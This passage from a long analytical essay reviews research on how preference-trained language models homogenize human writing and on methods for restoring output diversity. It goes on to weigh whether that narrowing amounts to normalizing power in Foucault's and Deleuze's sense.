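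InstructGPT gave writers less choice than GPT-3 because the five continuations it offered overlapped nearly twice as much (0.20 against 0.11). The passages that writers typed themselves repeated phrases no more than essays written without a model. Their own key points were also no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, although Padmakumar and He could not fairly compare these with the solo essays, where the writers had supplied every point. In this experiment, InstructGPT made the essays more alike without visibly changing what the writers contributed themselves. But each writer used it for only a few short essays, which may be too little to change anyone's habits.

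Both models in the experiment are now very old. The experiment also doesn't isolate preference training, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI released this version more than two years after GPT-3, so the two may differ in other ways. Later experiments support the broader finding that help from a chat-trained model makes texts more alike, but those that compare only writing with and without such a model lack the most informative comparison, between a base model and a tuned one. A good replication would use a current open base model and the versions of it saved after each stage of training.

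### Whose style do writers move toward?

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States each wrote four short texts in English. They wrote one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

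With suggestions, the average embedding similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts by people from the same country became more alike too. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% across all four tasks, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails alone. Guessing "India" for every email written with suggestions would have been right 55% of the time, so those emails retained hardly any differences the program could use.

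The emails matter because they contain few national foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. Correcting grammar doesn't explain the result either, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries. But Agarwal and colleagues overstated their certainty, because their main test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when all of them came from the same 118 people.

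Suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward that of unassisted Americans nearly twice as far as they moved Americans' writing toward that of unassisted Indians. GPT-4o's defaults are probably one reason. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. But the Indian participants also took 53% of their text from suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans, so they would have moved further even if the model's style had been equally foreign to both groups.

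In the examples that Agarwal and colleagues print, writing with suggestions seems to lose cultural detail. One unassisted writer describes Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, through the worship of the goddess Lakshmi and of cows. A writer with suggestions mentions family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would describe Christmas equally well. The evidence that people's preferences changed is much weaker. Thirteen of 24 unassisted Indians chose an Indian celebrity, compared with 16 of 36 who had suggestions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

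The suggestions increased the range of words within each Indian text to about the American level, but a writer can use a wider vocabulary and still sound more like everyone else. The experiment doesn't establish where the Western defaults came from, since GPT-4o could have learned them from the text it was first trained on, from raters or from both.

### How large is the effect across experiments?

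De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. They found a small increase in similarity that did not seem to be due to journals favouring positive results. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, puts it at d = 0.334. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation:

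d = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The groups' averages therefore differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would show more similarity than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference would be hard to notice in any one pair of stories, but it could matter when millions of people use a few similar models.

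De Rooij and Biskjaer found a weaker effect on very open tasks than on tasks that limited what a sensible answer could be about, even though open tasks leave more variety to lose. Perhaps people given a specific problem accept the model's obvious solutions, while people given a very open task can take even a common suggestion in many directions.

Individual writers may still benefit. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from AI raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. A writer who cares only about their own story has good reason to accept the help and may not notice the similarity, since it appears only when someone compares many stories.

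The same paper points out that in most of this research, people are responsible for the writing and the model assists. Many people now ask a model for a full draft and then adjust it. The results may not apply to this way of writing, where the model contributes far more of the text.

### When a model edits finished text

People also use models to polish what they have already written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which analyzed more than 880,000 texts and was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They scored the complexity of each text and compared the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean, before and after the rewriting.

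The paper's headline result is that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%, or about 11% to 29% in standard deviation. Its main table covers twelve comparisons, using three models, two sources of text and two instructions (to rephrase a text, and to correct its grammar and syntax). Variance fell in eleven of the comparisons. Ten of those reductions were significant, although one of the ten was only about 18%, which is below the headline range. In the twelfth comparison, Llama 3's corrections to research abstracts increased the variance by 23%.

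The rewritten texts largely kept their meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 for embedding similarity to the original. But rewriting can still remove details. In the paper's example, a captive in a wooden chair strains against leather bindings on wrists and ankles. GPT-3.5's shortened version left out the leather, the wrists, the ankles and the wood.

Because the test was controlled, it is good evidence that the models caused the changes in the text. But no human users took part, so it doesn't show how often real writers reject some of a model's changes or ask for a style of their own.

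Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting hides who wrote a text. They trained programs on original texts to guess the author's age group, gender, politics and other traits, then ran them on the rewritten versions. Accuracy scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.05 to 0.09, and the wrong guesses leaned toward older, male and Democratic authors. The rewriting seems to have moved texts toward a particular sort of writer, though programs trained only on originals might also misjudge any text in an unfamiliar style.

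Sourati and colleagues looked for the cause in links between particular words and traits, but their claims about these links are too strong. People who value loyalty used words about friends slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.075. After rewriting, the correlation was 0.060 and no longer statistically significant. The researchers count this as a lost marker of identity, but the correlation was already tiny and barely changed.

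### Before and after ChatGPT

The experiments can establish cause because the researchers controlled who received help or which texts a model rewrote, but they can't show how much writing in general has changed. Trends over time can show that, but many other things changed in the same years, so a trend alone doesn't identify the cause.

Sourati and colleagues studied nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news articles from the American site Patch, all published from 2018 onward. In all three, the variance of writing complexity declined relative to its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though in the abstracts it had already been falling for years. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, repeats the paper's claim of a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared, but the immediate drop was statistically significant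 only at Patch. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because local reporters had barely had time to try it.

To connect the decline with AI, they used a program that flags text as machine-written when it is unusually predictable. They then ran a Granger test to check whether adding the past share of flagged texts improved a forecast of variance based on past variance alone. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used a delay of up to 20 months, and ChatGPT had been available for only 24 months when the data ended.

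Even a convincing link of this kind would not show that people had begun to write differently, because the totals include model-written text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human texts have a variance of 1 and model texts have a variance of 0.25 around the same average. If models now write 20% of posts, the overall variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. That is a fall of 15%, even though people who still write unaided write exactly as before.

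Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for particular words instead. He gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the real ones. He scored each word by how many more of the model's endings contained it:

score = ln((model count + ½) / (human count + ½))

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, or about 314 times as often (a score of 5.75). Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek thinks the model may have learned these preferences mainly from English and carried them over to other languages.

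He then took the 20 most overused words in each language and counted them in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5%. The comparison words make the finding more credible, since a general change in the news should have affected both lists. But the increase shrinks to 9.9% for the top 50 words, and the frequency of the top 20 fell in eight languages, by as much as a third in Persian. The mix of outlets in the collection also changes from year to year, which Juzek could not correct for, and he makes no strong claim about cause.

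Some of these words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, so models may be speeding up existing fashions rather than starting new ones. Certain words can also become more common without a loss of variety. Juzek says his results don't mean that languages are becoming more similar overall, and he cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more of this vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

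Language models may affect wording and ideas in opposite ways. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, used personal statements by 372,793 college applicants to test the hypothesis that language models make wording more varied and ideas more alike. Sourati and colleagues found almost the reverse, that style became more uniform while meaning stayed largely intact. The two patterns are compatible if the model narrows whatever it supplies, whether style or ideas. A writer who pastes in a finished draft has already chosen the ideas, so only the style can change much, whereas an applicant who asks what to write about may get the same idea as other applicants.

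### Do people's own habits change?

The influence would be stronger if it lasted after people stopped using AI. According to PsyPost, de Rooij and Biskjaer separately examined the few studies that tested this and concluded only that the similarity may persist. They compare it to fixation, a psychological effect in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. Any example can cause fixation, but a popular model may give millions of people the same example at about the same time.

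Unscripted speech is useful for studying changed habits because people can't paste a model's sentences into it. Juzek cites two studies, by Yakura and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues, that found a shift toward AI-preferred words in spoken English after ChatGPT's release. He suggests that repeated exposure makes these words easier to process, so people come to accept them. Raters' preference for familiar text has a similar explanation, so the same tendency could affect both the raters who train the model and the public who read its output. This is plausible, but the spread of a few fashionable words is weak evidence that people think differently.

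Sourati and other researchers go further in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), which became an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They warn that widespread use of the same models could erode differences in language, perspective and reasoning. Grimmett calls the article an opinion paper in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, a news report from Sourati's university. It is best read as one, because it uses evidence from several fields to argue that there is a risk, and the researchers acknowledge in the preprint that there is still much to learn about the effect. The experiments on essays and stories support the article's claims about text far better than its claims about reasoning.

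### Writing so as not to look like a machine

People may also react against a model's style. Hacking used the term "looping effects" for what can happen when experts classify people. Those people learn of the classification and change their behavior, so the classification no longer fits and the experts have to revise it. Hacking contrasted this with classifying quarks, which are unaware of how they are classified. One of his main examples was multiple personality, where patients' symptoms changed along with how doctors and the media described the condition.

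Something similar could happen to writing. Suppose readers decide that "delve" is a sign of a chatbot, and a student who has always used the word stops using it to avoid suspicion. If enough people do the same, the word becomes rare in human writing and a stronger sign of a chatbot. If people who submit chatbot text delete the word too, it becomes a weaker sign, and suspicious readers have to look for another.

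There is some indirect evidence of this. Juzek cites work by Leiter and colleagues suggesting that the best-known marker words may decline after public attention, and other work finding that less conspicuous ones keep rising. A looping effect would produce roughly this pattern. But it could also appear without anyone changing their own style, if developers trained the habit out of newer models or users removed the famous words from text that a model wrote. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need writing from people who don't use a model, from before and after they learned which words attract suspicion.

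Some writers have more reason to adapt than others. Juzek notes that AI detectors have wrongly flagged non-native speakers of English more often, which can harm them in hiring or in investigations of cheating. A student in that position could be under pressure from both writing tools that suggest a standard style and detectors that flag text that is too predictable.

Avoiding a machine's style would not necessarily make writing more varied. Variety would increase if each writer replaced "delve" with a different word, but if they all consulted the same list of suspicious words and chose the same safe alternatives, their writing would become more alike.

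## Can the lost variety be restored?

Researchers can restore part of the lost variety, either by prompting a trained model differently or by changing how they train it. The gains are usually larger for wording than for ideas, and most methods reduce quality somewhat. More variety is not always the right goal, because a model that helps someone weigh a decision needs a different kind of variety from one that simulates an opinion poll.

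### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy needs no training. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks the model for five jokes and the probability of each. The user can read all five, or a program can draw one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The prompt can also ask only for answers with a probability below a limit such as 0.10, and lower limits produced more variety.

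Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever kind of request it receives. A request for one joke therefore gets a very common joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes gets a spread close to the one the base model learned. To check this, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests for one state kept producing answers such as California and Texas.

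Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests on poems, stories and jokes, measured by the distance between embeddings. Human raters also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
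| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list accounted for more than 90% of the improvement, so asking for probabilities as well added little. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from them on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, an ordinary request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones, compared with 77.6% for the verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

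The embedding scores could also hide repetition between lists. Each set of 30 answers came from six lists of five. If a model gave the same five jokes in every list, 83% of the pairs in the set would still contain two different jokes. A user would get five jokes instead of one, but would get no new ones by asking again.

The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, as judged by another language model, though less so in larger models. Versions in which the model reasoned first, or continued the list over several turns, improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

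Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it was still about 30% after DPO, two thirds of the base model's level. The trained model could therefore still produce much of the variety that direct requests don't bring out. Some of the missing third may not be worth recovering, since the base model's score also counts poor answers.

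### Changing what training rewards

In soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and closeness to the reference model, separate weights. With λ (lambda) as the weight on entropy and β as the other, the objective becomes:

J(π) = E[r(y)] + λ · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

Its optimum is:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/λ) · exp(r(y)/λ)

When λ equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. With β = 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer one of two answers that were equally common before training, the trained model gives that answer 98% of the time. Raising λ to 0.2 lowers that to 88%, and at λ = 1 it falls to 60%, matching the raters.

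A high λ weakens the reference model's influence by reducing the exponent β/λ. With β at 0.1 and λ at 1, an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes only about four times less likely, if both have the same reward. Filtering out bad text then depends almost entirely on the reward model. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate settings, and they suggest that random errors in the ratings are one reason quality falls at high settings.

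They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, and compared it with raising the temperature of a DPO model. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality, and soft preference learning gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings. In six, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO model's stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code. The two stories they print from soft preference learning are mostly readable and name different doctors, but both are about a doctor with a gravely ill relative.

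Variety also helped on hard mathematics problems, where the model had up to 128 attempts and only one had to be correct. On the hardest school problems, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO by 10% and needed about a third fewer attempts to match DPO's best result. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO formula and change the examples. For each prompt, they build a preference pair as follows:

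1. The model writes a pool of answers.
2. A reward model scores each one.
3. Answers near the highest score form one group, and answers near the lowest score form another.
4. The rarest answer in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected one.

In an invented example, a pool of answers has scores from 0.1 to 0.9. A common river metaphor scores 0.9 and a rare weaver metaphor scores 0.8. Ordinary DPO would use the river metaphor as the preferred answer. If the high-scoring group covers the top 30% of the score range, every answer above 0.66 qualifies, so the new method can use the weaver metaphor instead.

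The most striking result came from asking a small Llama model to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. In 10,000 outputs, the number of different names, places and jobs averaged 8.5% of the number of valid answers after one form of DPO, and 54.1% after the matching form of the new method. Quality scores barely differed. But training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result is weak evidence about variety on other requests.

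Lanchantin and colleagues also asked the model for five keywords for each of 1,000 story titles it had not trained on. One version of their method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a quality score 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned those keywords into full stories, the stories had only 15% more distinct words, and their quality score was about 2% lower.

Sun and colleagues instead add a curiosity reward to RLHF. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token the model has just chosen. The model gets a larger bonus when the prediction error is larger, but no bonus for choosing its most probable token. As the small network improves during training, the bonus for a once-surprising choice shrinks.

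Across four models and two tasks, the curiosity reward raised the share of distinct phrases by 9% to 40% compared with ordinary RLHF, while the main reward scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Similarity in meaning fell by only 1.6% to 6%. This restored 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning that RLHF had removed on summaries, and 17% to 48% on general instructions.

Most of the researchers behind *Diverse Preference Optimization* work at Meta, and Sun and colleagues work at Baidu. Both groups experimented on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and these experiments don't show that either company uses its method in a product.

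### Losing less during fine-tuning

Models lose much of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, so remedies applied afterward start with an already narrowed model. Klypa and Cherednichenko tried to prevent this loss with a new training formula called TOFU, short for Tempered Focal loss. It combines focal loss, which emphasizes rare examples, with GEM, which limits forgetting. Other researchers developed those two formulas, and Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested each separately.

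Ordinary fine-tuning raises p, the probability that the model gives to the next token in an example answer. TOFU multiplies each adjustment by a weight:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

Here γ (gamma) controls how strongly training favors tokens the model currently gives a low probability. At γ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.03, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 1.22. Training therefore concentrates on patterns the model has not yet learned.

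TOFU limits forgetting by calculating the loss from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2, sharpening at temperature 0.5 raises the right token's probability to 0.94. Because the loss is calculated as if the model were more certain than it is, training does less to eliminate the alternative.

In short stories by Mistral 12B, phrase overlap was 22.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.7 after TOFU, close to the base model's 11.4. Quality fell slightly, from 4.8 to 4.6 out of 5, but stayed well above the base model's 3.9. On short writing tasks, TOFU reduced overlap from 44.5 to 21.2, compared with 12.7 for the base model. TOFU also scored higher on NoveltyBench's count of distinct ideas.

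The drawback was greater in mathematics. For one Qwen model, the share of school problems solved at least once in several attempts rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, so someone who asks only once would be better off with the ordinary model. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe success rates as stagnant or slightly lower, which understates a fall of 13 percentage points.

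The TOFU paper leaves open how the method affects later reinforcement learning, which could remove the variety again. *PRISM* (2026) reports that another method, which lets users control how varied a model's samples are, preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

### How much variety should a model have?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Two are Overton and distributional pluralism, which Lake and colleagues used to describe the effects of training. The third, steerable pluralism, is the ability to answer faithfully from a requested viewpoint.

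The invented survey on income inequality shows how these aims differ. In it, 55% of people chose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy.

| Aim | What a successful model does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all the reasonable options in one answer |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues for a basic income when a user requests that viewpoint, and for lower taxes when a user requests that one |
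| Distributional pluralism | Over 100 separate answers, chooses the four options about 55, 20, 15 and 10 times |

A model that gives everyone the same complete overview achieves Overton pluralism, even though its effective number of answers is 1. A model that chooses each of the four options 25% of the time has the highest possible effective number, 4, but misrepresents the population, whose effective number is 3.2.

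The remedies also have different targets. Lanchantin and colleagues want all high-scoring answers to be about equally probable, which would mean the even split if all four options scored well. Soft preference learning at λ = 1 is meant to match the raters' proportions. Verbalized sampling approximates the proportions in training text, which may not match the opinions of any actual population.

Overton pluralism suits advice, where a user benefits from considering several options. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current training may already favor it, because long answers usually mention several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model directly for this purpose. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. If an option needed 15% support to qualify, the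 overview would leave out lower taxes. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that presenting every side can create a false balance.

Steerable pluralism suits writing assistance and other personalized uses, although a model asked to speak for a group may produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, but it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It also requires developers to choose a population, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they state whose judgments they are using, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. A model that matches the national figures exactly could still be badly wrong about one region.

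### New ideas or new words?

Measures of wording can make a remedy look more successful than it is. For the story title "The Eyes of the World", Lanchantin and colleagues got 31 distinct keywords from sixteen answers after DPO and 58 with their own method. The longer list includes "mysterious", "mystical", "enigmatic" and "inscrutable", which would probably lead to much the same story.

The curiosity reward had a similar limitation. On general instructions, it raised one Gemma model's share of distinct phrases slightly above its pre-RLHF level, but restored only 40% of the lost distance in meaning between responses. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded prompts, the spread of the embeddings also increased much more than the number of identifiable ideas.

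There is better evidence that verbalized sampling produces new ideas. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three printed examples were about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With verbalized sampling, the examples were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses during a dance. These examples were selected, but human raters also judged the plots to be more varied, with the average rating rising modestly from 2.74 to 3.06 on a four-point scale.

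Even if each model regained all its lost variety, different models would not necessarily become less alike, since two models with the same range of answers would still give users the same ideas.

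## Is this narrowing what critics mean by normalizing power?

This narrowing is mostly not what critics mean by normalizing power. Critics who describe language models in terms of power usually object to a standard that a few people set and a model then applies everywhere. A model can apply such a standard and still give very varied answers, and its output can narrow without anyone having set a standard. The two overlap in preference training, where raters' preference for familiar text can turn a statistical norm into a prescriptive one. They can also overlap when schools and companies use models to judge people.

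### What the critics object to

Theodoros Kouros, in a 2026 *AI & Society* article, argues that bias in language models comes from the institutions that develop and align them, rather than from a technical malfunction. On his account, RLHF takes particular people's judgments of what is "helpful" or "appropriate" and turns them into an objective that a company can apply at any scale. Norms that could easily have been different become fixed standards, which then influence what counts as a reasonable explanation.

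InstructGPT fits this description well, since its reward model applied what it had learned from about 40 contractors to answers that none of them had seen. But the argument doesn't require variety to fall. When 60% of raters prefer one of two equally common answers, ordinary RLHF can produce a model that gives that answer 98% of the time, while soft preference learning can produce one that gives it 60% of the time. The raters' judgments have become the same fixed score in both cases, so Kouros's objection applies equally to the more varied model. The score is fixed only until developers collect new ratings and replace the model, which they often do.

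*Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) makes a related argument using Michael Power's idea of the "audit society", in which organizations govern work through performance indicators and quality checks. A reward model resembles an audit because it takes in a piece of text and returns a single number. This comparison would also hold if training didn't narrow the model's output. But the paper adds that companies want consistent, low-risk models they can sell as business software, which would make some narrowing a goal of training. A bank, for example, wants its assistant to explain an overdraft the same way every time.

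Other critics combine Foucault with Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher who argued that "societies of control" were replacing the disciplinary societies Foucault had described. Deleuze compared disciplinary institutions to fixed moulds, and control to a mould that keeps changing shape. On this reading, benchmarks such as the bar exam or a university entrance test are a form of discipline, because developers use them to rank models against each other. Reinforcement learning is a form of control, because it adjusts the model to whatever the company currently considers legally, morally and socially acceptable. These critics conclude that the model's possible output is restricted in ways users can't see.

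This argument requires a limit on what a model will write, but the outputs within that limit can still vary widely. A model might write a thousand different poems about time and refuse every request for a poem about a particular politician. Researchers who counted only the distinct poems about time would miss the restriction. The comparison with Deleuze is also looser than it looks, because a released model's parameters normally stay the same between updates, no matter how much negative feedback users give.

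A different criticism starts from Friedrich Nietzsche and concerns self-formation. On this view, people have no fixed essence and become who they are partly by contesting the descriptions and ideals that others offer them. For example, two friends who disagree about what makes a good parent can change each other's minds. Language models make this kind of exchange difficult. Users may not know they are reading a model's output, nobody can fully explain why the model produced it, and rejecting an answer doesn't stop the model from giving it to other people. Old beliefs therefore keep circulating, and the world becomes more uniform.

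Only the last step depends on sameness. A model could give every user a different story, matched to what that user already believed. People would then find it harder to question their ideals, but they wouldn't become more alike. The argument may also underestimate users. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 963 Facebook users, 27% disagreed with the labels the platform had assigned them. People can evidently reject a machine's description of them, though changing the system that produced it is much harder.

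*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) comes closer to a complaint about variety, warning that feedback training can homogenize values and expression in favour of what dominant social groups consider proper. But even this complaint is more about whose norms are favoured than how much variety is lost. It would still apply to a model that learned twenty styles instead of one if they all came from the same dominant group, even though the model's output would be more varied.

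### Three positions on the connection

Narrowing could be seen as the same thing as normalization. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) comes close to this view by defining homogenization as the collapse of a model's output into "normativity", meaning a pull that draws different paths in the same direction. This is almost the opposite of what Canguilhem means by the word, which is the capacity to set new norms.

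In Rios-Sialer's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex relationships became more common, though some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner" still made the nurse a woman. The experiment used only one prompt and one model, but it shows which kinds of people the model leaves out by default, which a count of distinct stories would not show.

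The definition is too broad, however. Rios-Sialer gives gravity as an example of normativity because it pulls every body downward, but no one judges bodies by how they fall. If a pull in one direction were enough, people who all bought the same cheap shoes would be subject to normalizing power, and the term would no longer describe a kind of power.

A more cautious view treats narrowing as a symptom of normalization. Raters apply a standard, training pushes answers toward it, and researchers who measure the lost variety detect the standard's effect. On this view, narrowing and normalization should often occur together, but narrowing could have other causes, and normalization could occur without it.

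In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) give good reasons for keeping the statistical and prescriptive meanings of "norm" apart, since people can use an expression very often without making it correct. A sceptic could go further and say that the link between narrower output and normalizing power is only a play on that word. Liapis and Panagopoulos don't conclude that the two meanings are unconnected, though. In their account, a common expression has become a norm when people correct departures from it, when they expect one another to use it, or when an institution writes it into a template or marking scheme.

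### Four cases

These views make different predictions about cases in which variety and norms come apart.

| Case | Narrowing? | Prescriptive norm? |
|---|---|---|
| A model asked for a random number keeps answering 42 | Yes | No |
| A school ranks very different essays on one scale | No | Yes |
| Teachers mark pupils down for departing from a model's phrasing | Yes | Yes |
| A novelist browses varied text from a base model and scores none of it | No | No |

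Suppose a model is asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answers 42 half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining 99 numbers. Its effective number of answers is about 20, compared with 100 for a fair draw. The model may favour 42 because Douglas Adams's comic science fiction made the number famous, and preference training could have strengthened the habit by rewarding familiar text. But nobody holds up 42 as the right answer or corrects a person who picks 58. If narrowing were the same as normalization, this habit would count as an exercise of power, which seems wrong.

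In the school, ten pupils write about time and each uses a different metaphor. A program scores every essay for clarity from 0 to 100, and the school sends anyone who scores below 60 to extra lessons. As in Foucault's schools, every pupil has a score, a rank and perhaps a remedy. Researchers who measured only the variety of ideas would find no problem, because the effective number of metaphors is 10, the highest possible for ten essays.

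Someone who sees narrowing as a symptom of normalizing power could reply that it will appear later, once pupils have learned what scores well. Their sentences may become more alike in structure. But a standard for clarity might never affect their choice of metaphor, so the ideas that researchers were counting might never narrow.

Liapis and Panagopoulos describe the case with both features. They offer it as an illustration and don't claim that it has happened. In it, teachers adopt a model's phrases for their feedback or assessment criteria, reuse them in several classes, and put them into the rubric. Pupils who write differently then lose marks.

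The novelist's case still involves statistical norms, because a base model has learned what is usual in its training text. But no one requires the novelist to write that way. Padmakumar and He's experiment is consistent with treating this as a milder case, since essays written with a base model did not differ clearly from essays written alone.

The first two cases show that narrowing and normalization are different things. The sceptic is also wrong that the connection is only a play on words, because typicality bias leads raters to prefer an answer partly because it is common. The view that narrowing is a symptom of normalization holds up best, although the symptom is unreliable.

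### Applying Foucault's tests

The results of the five tests drawn from Foucault's texts depend on whether one applies them to a model's answers or to people.

The first test is whether there is a standard, and preference training has one in the reward model's scores. Users can't look it up as they could a word in a dictionary. Liapis and Panagopoulos note that language models can have the homogenizing effect of a standard "without an explicit codifier". Someone writing with a model's suggestions can only infer the standard from the wording it offers.

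A chatbot's answers also clearly meet the test for measurement and ranking, since contractors rank them and the reward model scores them. A person who asks a chatbot for a metaphor doesn't receive a score, but a job applicant does if the employer uses a model to rate résumés, as the firms did in Kim and colleagues' simulation.

Training makes answers that deviate from what scores well less likely. For people, the consequences of deviating depend on the institution. Many applicants in that simulation got no interview from any firm. A student whom an AI detector wrongly flags may face a cheating investigation, but a writer who ignores a suggested phrase usually loses nothing.

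The answers fail the fourth test, knowledge of individuals. A teacher who knows that a pupil is eight answers short expects that same pupil to improve. In preference training, nobody keeps a record of a single answer, such as one river metaphor, or works to improve it. The training program uses the answer's score to adjust the model and moves on to other answers.

The model is more like the pupil, since developers examine it, compare it with others and retrain it. But this doesn't show it can be a subject of power. Kristian D'Amato, writing about ChatGPT in 2024, describes Foucault's subject as a participant that speaks and acts, and that is both an object and a subject of power and knowledge. ChatGPT produces speech, but that meets only part of the description. Some philosophers also argue that excluding nonhumans from power relations is itself an exercise of power. Even if they are right,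 they need to explain what a model could gain or lose by conforming.

Raters pass the fourth test more easily than models do. OpenAI screened applicants for the InstructGPT contract work partly by how closely their judgments matched its researchers'. An applicant whom a company knows by an agreement score, and rejects if that score is too low, is in much the same position as Foucault's pupil. Studies of narrowing measure what the model writes, not how the company chose its raters.

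The last test concerns self-control. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) compares alignment with pastoral power, Foucault's term for governing people by caring for and guiding them. It argues that developers not only forbid harmful output but also try to form a model that would not want to produce it. This argument doesn't depend on reduced variety, but it assumes that the model has something like wants. A prisoner in the Panopticon knows that he could misbehave and decides not to. A drop in an answer's probability doesn't by itself show that the model has made a similar decision.

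People would pass the fifth test if they changed their own sentences because those sentences sounded unprofessional beside a chatbot's. There is little direct evidence that people do this, and much of the borrowing seems routine. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates by Liang and colleagues that peer reviews for AI conferences contained more model-modified text when reviewers submitted them close to the deadline or reported low confidence. A rushed reviewer who pastes in a paragraph hasn't necessarily accepted a new standard for good reviewing, so reviews could become more alike without anyone passing the test.

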